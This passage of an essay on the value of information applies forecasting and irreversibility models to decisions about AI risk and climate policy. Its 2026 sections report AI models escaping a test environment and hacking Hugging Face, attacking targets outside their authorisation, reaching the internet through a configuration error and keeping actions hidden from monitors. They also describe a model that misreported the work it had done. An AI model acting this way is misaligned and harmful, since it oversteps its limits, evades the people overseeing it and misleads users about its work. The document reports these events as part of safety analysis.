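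Millner and Heyen tested this on forecasts of the paths of Atlantic hurricanes. Between 1970 and 2015, errors fell most for forecasts several days ahead. Yet for a user who can change plans fairly easily, most of the added value came from the smaller improvements at short range. Even for users who find it very hard to change plans, improvements in forecasts more than 96 hours ahead accounted for less than 15 percent of the gain. In the published version (Millner and Heyen 2021, in *Prediction*), they stress that large long-run uncertainty does not by itself create a need for long-run forecasts. In an article by the American Economic Association, Millner advised decision makers to consider what they are likely to know later and remember that they can adjust.

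AI timelines fit this model only partly. It assumes that someone who makes a bad choice bears the loss and can choose again in the next period, but a funder who is unprepared when AGI arrives may not get another chance. It also treats the best actions in different years as independent, but a funder who learned that AGI will not arrive by 2030 would know much more about what to do in both 2029 and 2031. Finally, it assumes that its user is too small to affect the events she is forecasting, which may be true of a foundation but not of a leading AI developer.

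Short-range warning is also especially valuable in Cook and Corlouer's model, which does include a single arrival date. They added a "fire alarm" that gives the funder certain notice that AGI is six months away, in time to spend a tenth of her remaining money. This raises U by 36 percent, and a year's warning, in which she can spend a fifth, raises it by 56 percent. Learning which of Cook's two timeline models is true adds at most 10 percent if the two are equally likely. However, the alarm is never false, and its value comes partly from the funder's ability to spend the money well in the last months, which would require having projects ready before it sounded.

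## Measuring how informative a forecasting question is

Cook could put a value on timeline forecasts because his model includes what the funder does with her money. Most research on which forecasting questions to ask leaves out decisions and instead measures informativeness, which is how much someone expects the answer to one question to reduce her uncertainty about another. Several of these studies call their measure "value of information", although it doesn't depend on whether anyone would act differently.

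The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If someone gives an event a probability p, her entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50 percent and falls to zero at 0 and 100 percent. Now take a nearer question that she thinks has a probability q of being answered "yes". If her probability for the event would become p₁ after a "yes" and p₀ after a "no", the informativeness of that question is

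H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Suppose a funder puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent. She thinks there is an even chance that some AI system will pass a certain test of dangerous abilities by 2030. If one does, she will raise her estimate to 5 percent, and if none does, she will lower it to 1 percent. The entropy of her estimate is 0.194 bits now. It would be 0.286 bits after a pass and 0.081 bits after a fail, which averages to 0.184 bits. Learning the answer would therefore reduce her uncertainty by about 0.011 bits on average, or 5.6 percent.

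A pass would leave her with more entropy than she has now, because 5 percent is closer to an even chance than 3 percent is. Researchers often prefer a second formula, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new probability p′ is from the old one and is never negative:

KL = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

For the funder, this is 0.008 bits after a pass and 0.013 after a fail, which again average 0.011. The two formulas give different values for a single answer but always have the same average over the possible answers.

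Suppose the funder is considering a precaution that would remove the whole risk. She thinks its drawbacks are as bad as a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so 10 percent is her threshold probability. She rejects the precaution at 3 percent and would still reject it at 1 or 5 percent, so the question about the test has no VOI for her.

A less informative question could be worth more. Suppose she sees a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a major accident by 2030. An accident would raise her estimate to 12 percent, and without one, it would fall to about 2.5 percent. This question removes only 0.006 bits of uncertainty, but an accident would persuade her to take the precaution. The table compares the two questions at three thresholds and by the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts' squared error.

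| Measure | Test of dangerous abilities | Major accident |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entropy removed | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Share of expected Brier penalty removed | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| VOI as a share of EVPI, threshold 2% | 26% | 0 |
| VOI as a share of EVPI, threshold 4% | 17% | 14% |
| VOI as a share of EVPI, threshold 10% | 0 | 4% |

### The decision that entropy assumes

Howard objected that Shannon's theory ignores consequences. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it matches the value of news in at least one decision problem, and they work out which measures are valid.

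In their simplest decision, someone chooses between two actions based on whether her probability is above or below a threshold. News that moves her probability across the threshold is worth the distance from the threshold to her new probability, and any other news is worth nothing. If the threshold is 50 percent, moving from 49 to 90 percent is worth 0.4, while moving from 51 to 90 percent is worth zero.

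Frankel and Kamenica proved that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions. No news can contain a negative amount of information, news that leaves beliefs unchanged must contain none, and the average total from several pieces of news must not depend on the order in which they are read. The obvious measure, the number of percentage points by which an estimate moves, fails the last condition. Suppose an event has a probability of 50 percent, and one report will settle whether it happens while another will move the estimate to 40 or 60 percent. If the decisive report is read first, the estimate moves 50 points in total. If it is read second, the estimate moves 10 points and then an average of 48, for a total of 58.

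Entropy does meet the conditions, and the decision behind it is which probability to report. As Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) note in *CruxBench*, expected entropy reduction equals VOI under the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. She does best by reporting her true belief p, for an expected score of −H(p). If she knew the outcome, she would score zero, so her EVPI is H(p). A question's informativeness is then the EVSI of its answer for a forecaster who cares only about her score.

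She might want different questions under a different scoring rule. The accident question is slightly better than the test question under the Brier score, but the test question is much better under entropy.

Entropy is also proportional to the EVPI of a choice between two actions, summed over every possible threshold r with weight 1/(r(1 − r)). Equal weights give the Brier score's measure instead. An analyst who ranks questions by entropy is therefore acting as if the decision might have any threshold, with a threshold near 1 percent counting about 25 times as much as one near 50 percent. This is reasonable when she serves many readers whose decisions she doesn't know, but it can be badly wrong for a reader with one known threshold. The 0.011 bits from the test question, for example, come entirely from thresholds between 1 and 5 percent.

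### Interviewing experts to find better questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict long-term risks, has tried to find questions that are informative about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. The interviewer then asked for an event, at least 10 percent likely by a date such as 2030, that would raise this probability a lot. Interviewees then assumed this event had happened and looked for a further event by a later date, and so on. The result is a conditional tree, a chain of events with a new risk estimate after each one.

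The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each one, then around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They estimated the probability of a "yes" and what they would think the extinction risk was if that happened. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

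In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues define their measure as the expected KL divergence divided by the entropy of the extinction question. A score of 5 percent means that the rater expects the answer to remove 5 percent of their uncertainty about extinction. Without the division, people who are nearly certain would give every question a tiny score. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million, for instance, can consistently expect at most a one in a thousand chance of learning something that raises it to 0.1 percent. A footnote in the appendix wrongly equates KL divergence with the fall in entropy for a "yes" answer alone, but this doesn't affect the scores, which average over both answers.

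These were the five highest-scoring questions from the interviews and the best one from the platforms:

| Event | Date | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely, or using their money or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% |
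| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens possible and fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% |
| From the platforms: OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | 2027 | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The platforms had proportionally more questions about the speed of AI progress and fewer about alignment or harm from AI.

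The ninefold advantage probably overstates what interviews alone can achieve. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had passed a filter that relied partly on quick ratings by the same eight people, while the researchers picked the platform questions for their popularity. The platforms also weren't trying to find informative questions. Many of their users want to know who will win an election, whether or not the answer helps them predict anything else. The filter wasn't very reliable, since it had originally rejected the question that ended up with the highest score.

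Single raters had a large effect on the averages. One superforecaster saw a 0.5 percent chance that AI systems would shut many people out of voting or their bank accounts by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if this happened. By the formula, the question removes 25 percent of that person's uncertainty. The published mean is 3.55 percent, so the other seven raters' scores must average about 0.5 percent. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any two of the interview questions.

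The questions were also hard to answer, and many forecasters at first gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their overall estimates. Nobody knows how accurate people are at forecasts of this kind over several decades. Seven of the superforecasters took another survey in early 2024, and their average extinction risk was 0.94 percent, up from about 0.25 percent in July 2023. The rise came from two people who had roughly quadrupled their estimates. The researchers could not tell whether the two had changed their minds because of events or just because they had thought through scenarios.

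Eleven experts who were much more worried about AI, putting the risk of extinction at 17 percent on average, rated random subsets of the questions. They gave the highest score, 14.7 percent, to the question of whether there will still be no aligned human-level AI in 2070. The superforecasters gave that question 0.4 percent. The experts' scores averaged 5.9 percent for questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070 and 0.6 percent for those that resolve by 2030. The answers they would find most informative would therefore come too late for most decisions that funders and governments face now.

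### Questions that could settle a disagreement

The eight superforecasters had already spent weeks arguing about AI risk with people who disagreed with them, in an "adversarial collaboration" that ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and *Risk Analysis* published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

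The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's went from 25 to 20 percent. Even that fall had little to do with the debate, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

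The researchers used a measure called value of discrimination to find questions that might bring two people closer to agreement. It is the amount by which a question's answer is expected to reduce the distance between their estimates, and it is negative if the answer is expected to increase that distance. The researchers first measure the current distance, using the KL divergence in both directions. They then calculate the distance after each possible answer and average the results, weighting each answer by its probability. Since the two people may disagree about those probabilities, the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds.

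For example, suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 20 percent and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent. The question is whether evaluators will find that AI systems can copy themselves and resist shutdown by 2030. These numbers are made up:

| | Probability of such a finding | Risk if they find it | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 80% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

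The compromise probability of a finding is 50 percent. Given that probability, the gap between the two estimates would shrink on average from 19.9 to about 16.1 percentage points, or by 19 percent. Measured by KL divergence, it would shrink by 29 percent.

Almost all of this comes from their disagreement about what evaluators will find. If they both gave a finding the same probability, the average gap in percentage points would not change, unless some answer made the sceptic more worried than the other person. This is because each person's estimate, averaged over the possible answers, must equal her current estimate. A question can therefore be highly informative for both people without bringing them closer on average. The best cruxes for settling a disagreement are events that one side expects and the other doesn't.

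The participants' strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which people often discuss in this context, were not strong cruxes.

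The disagreement came mostly from different expectations about the more distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the probability of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Events before 2030 will settle few of these disagreements.

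Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign that surprising evidence had appeared. A funder could not do much with this crux, because a change of mind among respected colleagues is only useful to learn about after those colleagues have found a reason for it.

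Settling the disagreement might not change a decision. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25 percent chance. For people whose threshold for action is below 1 percent, a crux that moved them from one figure to the other would have no value. A crux that moved the median sceptic up from 0.12 percent could change a decision, however. In Jones's baseline model of safety spending, the best choice is to spend nothing if the extinction risk over ten years is below about 0.24 percent, so the two groups' medians probably fall on opposite sides of his threshold.

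### Estimating informativeness from market prices

Surveys of this kind depend on what people say they would think after an event, whereas *CruxBench* uses what bettors actually did. It tests how well AI language models can come up with informative questions, using 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract's price reflects the probability bettors give to an event.

Dai and colleagues gave each of eight models up to ten news articles about a Polymarket question and asked for a crux that would resolve within a set 30-day window. Another model then searched the news to determine how and when the crux had resolved. The researchers calculated the KL divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the average in the 24 hours after. A crux that nobody could resolve scored zero, so a model could not gain by being vague.

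A single price change doesn't show how informative a crux was, because only one of its answers can come true. If the funder's test of dangerous abilities were a crux in a market, observers would see a divergence of either 0.008 or 0.013 bits, not the average of 0.011. But if the market's prices are well calibrated, then over many cruxes each answer comes true about as often as its price implies, and the mean of the observed values is an unbiased estimate of a model's average informativeness. The prices in this data were well calibrated, as the average price after an event was very close to the price before it.

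| Source of the crux | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model | 0.009 |
| A random time in the window | 0.007 |
| The best time in the window, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the three strongest models did significantly better than a random time, and the tests did not correct for the number of models. The hindsight figure is a ceiling that no model could be expected to reach, since the largest price move in a month may come from news that nobody predicted. Scores rose with the models' general ability (correlation 0.90). The researchers chose older questions that had already resolved, so they could not include newer models that might have seen the answers in training.

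The main difficulty is telling how much of a price change is due to the crux, because other news in those 48 hours and random trading also move the price. These movements sometimes cancel out part of a crux's effect, but they raise the score on average because KL divergence is never negative. The score for a random time is a rough estimate of this increase, and subtracting it leaves about 0.009 bits for the best model. Some of that may still not be due to the cruxes, since a model could score well by choosing events that happen on busy days, such as the day of a summit, when the market is reacting to several things at once.

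The opposite error is also possible, because a question can score too low when the market price already reflects earlier news. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in 2025, Polymarket ran a question on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a crux on whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one on whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two suspects on October 25, and the price moved enough to give Claude's crux a score of 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, and DeepSeek's crux scored only 0.002 bits. Someone who had heard nothing since the theft would have learned at least as much from the charges as from the arrests.

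As a check, Dai and colleagues told three other models how each crux had resolved and asked them to forecast the original question. Knowing the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes reduced their average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, where lower is better. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, although they scored nearly as high in bits. Many of its high-scoring cruxes were about public announcements, which can move a market without being strong evidence of the final outcome.

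### Adding a threshold

None of these three studies includes an action, but the survey answers contain almost everything needed to calculate VOI except a threshold, the probability above which an action is worth taking. The threshold matters for the superforecaster who would go from 0.1 to 10 percent if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. If a precaution that removes the whole risk is worth taking above 1 percent, the answer would be worth 45 percent of perfect information, compared with 25 percent by entropy. If the precaution were worth taking only above 20 percent, the answer would be worth nothing.

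The same calculation can be done roughly for the question the concerned experts found most informative, whether there will still be no aligned human-level AI in 2070. They gave this a probability of 46 percent on average. A "yes" would multiply their average estimate of the extinction risk by about 1.5, from 17 percent to about 25 percent, and a "no" would lower it to about 10 percent. These are averages, and individual experts would move by different amounts. But a typical member of the group who thinks a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 3 percent would take it now and after either answer.

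## Waiting in order to learn

In most of the examples so far, someone gets a forecast and then makes a single choice. She may instead be able to delay the choice until she knows more, which matters most if one of her options is permanent. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because she will learn something before she has to make it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 while studying projects that might irreversibly damage the environment (*Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures*, 2016). The same year, Claude Henry published a paper on what he called the "irreversibility effect", which is that expecting to learn more tends to favour options that can be changed later.

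### A deployment that nobody can undo

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run its country's payment networks. Banks would scrap their old software and dismiss the staff who ran it, so they could never go back. There is a 30 percent chance that the system has a serious flaw. In made-up numbers, the country would gain 10 points a year if the system is sound and lose 20 if it is flawed, an average gain of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point a year. The government counts only this year and next. It expects 2 points from deploying now and 1 from deploying next year, so it should deploy now if it will learn nothing in the meantime.

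Now suppose a laboratory will find out by next year whether the system is flawed. A government that waits will deploy only if the system is sound, so it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. A government that has already deployed cannot use the finding and still expects 2 points, so it is better to wait. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 1 point to 7, so the quasi-option value is 6 points. This is also the EVPI of next year's decision. In 1980, Conrad equated quasi-option value with the expected value of information. A government that compared deploying now only with never deploying would deploy, because 2 points is more than zero, and would give up the 5 extra points it could expect from waiting.

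The argument for waiting depends on both learning and irreversibility. If the banks could switch back, a government that deployed now would expect 1 point this year and 7 next year, because it could withdraw a flawed system as soon as the laboratory reported. If it waited, it would only lose this year's expected benefit.

If the laboratory's study is equally reliable for sound and flawed systems, waiting is better than deploying now as long as the study is right more than about 62 percent of the time. If the study never raises a false alarm, waiting is better even if it catches only one flaw in six.

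### When expected learning does not favour caution

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) gives a short general proof that when a choice is completely irreversible, the prospect of better information can move someone from committing to waiting, but never the other way. Learning more later never lowers the value of waiting, and it doesn't change the value of committing now, because someone who has committed can't act on what she learns. Epstein also shows that a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways should pave less now the more she expects to learn about the value of farms and roads.

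It does not hold for every choice that reduces later options. In one of Epstein's later examples, a saver will learn more about the return on her investments before she decides how much to keep invested. Spending now leaves her less to invest later. Better information makes each dollar she saves more useful, which is a reason to save, but it also improves her future overall, which is a reason to spend. If her relative risk aversion is below 1, she saves more. At exactly 1 the effects cancel, and above 1 she saves less. At 2 and 3, two of the three values Jones used in his growth model, the prospect of a better forecast would lead her to spend more now.

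Later papers differ on how common such exceptions are. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that only a restricted class of preferences favours caution for every possible signal. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The results are compatible because a preference can favour caution for most realistic signals without favouring it for every possible one.

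Waiting can also cause losses that the country can never recover, for example if criminals are attacking the old payment networks during a year's delay. With a perfect study, the government should still wait if those losses are below 5 points. With a study that is right 70 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 3.1 points before subtracting the losses, so the government should wait only if they are below 1.1 points.

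Climate policy has this problem too, because carbon dioxide keeps building up in the atmosphere while a government waits to learn more about warming. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points may be near. It cites studies in which the damage from delay usually outweighs the benefit of learning under realistic assumptions.

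More precise information can make a disaster more likely. In *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026), this happens when an activity is already close to permanent collapse and people react strongly to news about it. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that getting the information doesn't change the payoffs or the probabilities of the states.

### A model in which time brings the information

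*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. In its model, the new technology makes output grow faster in any sector that uses it. The technology may also have very harmful uses, which a "disaster" would reveal at an unknown date. Some sectors using it at that point would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be proportional to the technology's capability.

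The planner learns only by waiting. If μ is her probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming, then each year without one lowers μ according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Adopting the technology in more sectors does not make this any faster. In their example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 0.05, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster. The yearly damage is one to five times what a sector produces with it. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4 percent. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

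| Years without a disaster | Probability that one will come | Share if the technology grows 2.6% a year | Share if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

After the first two decades, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Damage grows with capability, so a permanent disaster would be worse. Delay also loses less present value, because output growth of 3.8 percent a year nearly offsets a discount rate of 4 percent. But if the damage is less than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

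Private firms would adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or barring it until a set date from the sectors where it could do the most harm. They add that early adoption might help people learn about misuse, which could be a reason to try the technology in a few sectors first.

### A model in which deployment brings the information

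*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who chooses how widely to deploy AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding this out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with "lab learning", in which harm can be discovered without deployment, with a fixed probability.

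The payment example fits his model if the government can start with only some of the banks. The table shows the share of banks that should adopt the system in the first year, calculated without discounting. On present beliefs, the system is worth deploying at a 30 percent chance of a flaw but not at 35 percent.

| How the government learns | Banks can switch back, 30% chance of a flaw | Banks can switch back, 35% | Banks cannot switch back, 30% | Banks cannot switch back, 35% |
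|---|---|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| From a laboratory that finds any flaw | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the banks that use the system | 100% | 100% | 58% | 46% |

When the banks can switch back, learning by doing makes early deployment more attractive. If the chance of a flaw is 35 percent, the government expects to lose half a point in the first year, but it finds out whether the system is sound and gains 6.5 points on average in the second. It should deploy everywhere as long as the chance of a flaw is below 50 percent, compared with 33 percent if deploying taught it nothing.

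When banks cannot switch back, each additional bank that adopts the system makes a flaw more likely to show up, but is also stuck with the system if one does. An optimistic government therefore holds back, and a pessimistic one tries the system on a limited scale. In this example, a trial is worthwhile up to a probability of about 38 percent. The formula in Gans's January 2024 manuscript puts the limit at 43 percent, but above 38 percent the expected losses from the trial exceed the government's gain. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that investing gradually can be best when the investment itself speeds up learning.

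Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay, while Gans often recommends speed, mainly because they disagree about where the information comes from. Each assumption fits some harms from AI. A developer can test in a laboratory whether a model can break into computer systems. But according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans thinks the costs of misinformation, disrupted education and lost jobs are hard to assess without real use. He also says most current worries are about familiar kinds of harm, like those people feared from the internet.

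Gans's argument for adopting AI quickly is much weaker when the possible harm is a catastrophe. In his model, the planner sees the harm and, if adoption is reversible, stops using AI and loses nothing further. If the first clear sign of a dangerous AI were an unrecoverable disaster, the information would come too late to use. Learning also has value only if there is an alternative to switch to. Gans therefore recommends funding several different ways of building AI, because by the time a harm appears, the dominant one may be too far ahead to replace.

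Lab learning is not a strong argument for every pause either, because a short pause has to produce information much faster than the passage of time does. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gans, writing in Business and Finance, found no sign that anyone had paused. At the learning rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, six months without a disaster would have lowered the probability of a disaster only from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

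### The evidence dilemma and if-then commitments

The International AI Safety Report, written for policymakers by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems can gain new abilities faster than researchers can gather evidence about the risks. A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late.

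An if-then commitment is one response to this. A developer or government names a finding in advance, such as a model's ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and states what it will do if tests produce that finding. The funder in the EVSI calculation made the same kind of plan when she chose the best action for each possible study result.

People who disagree about timelines can agree on such a plan. Suppose one official gives a 10 percent chance that AI will have this ability within two years and another gives 70 percent. They may never agree on whether to pay for expensive safeguards today. But if both think the safeguards are worth their cost once AI has the ability, they can both accept a rule that requires them at that point, though the first official thinks the rule is less likely to take effect within two years.

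The officials still need a forecast if the safeguards take time to build. If the safeguards take a year, a test that detects the ability on the day it appears leaves a year without protection. The officials would have to set the trigger at a weaker ability that usually appears a year earlier, and they would need evidence of how long that gap is. The plan also fails if the tests miss the ability or if whoever made the commitment drops it.

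OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains rules of this kind. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that its Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI already required monitoring during training and evaluation, and it then extended the requirement to whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

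The most serious warning that summer came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety framework. A developer that writes its own if-then rules can improve them as it learns, but it can also weaken them when they become burdensome.

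### What the delays of 2026 bought

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, which now adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Much of this was preparation, useful whatever OpenAI learned about its models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until smaller runs and tests had given more evidence that its models behaved as intended. This longer pause is closer to the payment example, because whether the run went ahead could depend on the results.

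The incident also led to a new test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attacked targets outside its authorisation 48 percent of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The difference is large, but it comes from the developer's test of its own product. Later in September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

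OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no easy way that agents could have reached the internet while evading its monitors.

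These 11 days were clearly valuable because the results changed what OpenAI did. But the results mostly showed how well OpenAI could contain its models, and much less whether the models would try to escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

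The clearest case of a test changing a decision was GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had been expected to release the model in October, but Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in late September that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of its instructions or at telling users what work it had done. A release would have been only partly reversible, because OpenAI could have withdrawn the model but not undone whatever it had already done for users.

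On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes improvements in the model's professional work and efficiency but gives no result for the problems that had stopped its predecessor's release. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first public model with a "High" rating for the ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI therefore extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. The delay kept a model with known faults off the market for seven weeks. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI used those weeks to correct the faults without a comparison of the two models on the same tests.

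### "An extra year or two"

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI developers to pace their progress and asked for "an extra year or two". In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, two years without a disaster would lower the probability of one only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. In Bostrom's model, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait is less than one year when the risk starts at 20 percent and much longer than two years when it starts at 50 percent.

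Some of the benefit of waiting would remain even if nobody's estimate of the risk changed. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that AI advances far faster than political institutions can respond. An extra year could let a legislature finish a law it already knows it needs.

How much a developer learns from a delay depends on when the delay comes. Most of what OpenAI found out in 2026 came from tests on models it had already trained, and a year's pause before training them could not have produced the same evidence. This favours holding a model back after training, while its developer can still change or abandon it. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased, so a developer who plans to learn this way has to secure its test environments first.

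## How fast uncertainty shrinks: climate sensitivity and alignment difficulty

How much a developer gains from a delay depends partly on how fast anyone can learn how difficult alignment is. Climate sensitivity plays a similar part in climate policy. It is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm, on average, if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed at that level. The higher it is, the more harm the same emissions do, and the faster a government should cut them. Climate scientists have spent more than forty years trying to measure it, and economists have estimated what knowing it would be worth.

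### Four decades of estimates

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Most of the later estimates in the table come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments. In the IPCC estimates, "likely" means a chance of at least about two in three.

| Year | Assessment | Likely range | Width |
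|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 2020 | Review of several lines of evidence | 2.6–4.1°C | 1.5°C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C | 1.5°C |

The IPCC narrowed the range in 2007. In 2013 it widened the range again, to the same width as Charney's 34 years earlier, and dropped its best estimate of 3°C. Scientists had learned a lot over those 34 years, but the range hadn't narrowed, as the climate scientist Andrew Dessler says in Scientific American's *Worst- and Best-Case Scenarios for Warming Less Likely, Groundbreaking Study Finds*.

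The 2020 review halved the width of the climate sensitivity range by combining independent lines of evidence. In a Skeptical Science article, the review team gave a chance of less than 5 percent that sensitivity is below 2°C and of 6 to 18 percent that it is above 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 range, which *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) quotes, is equally narrow. Its lower end is 1°C higher than in 2013, but its upper end is only 0.5°C lower. Two thirds of the narrowing therefore came from ruling out mild warming, although severe warming would call for the most precaution.

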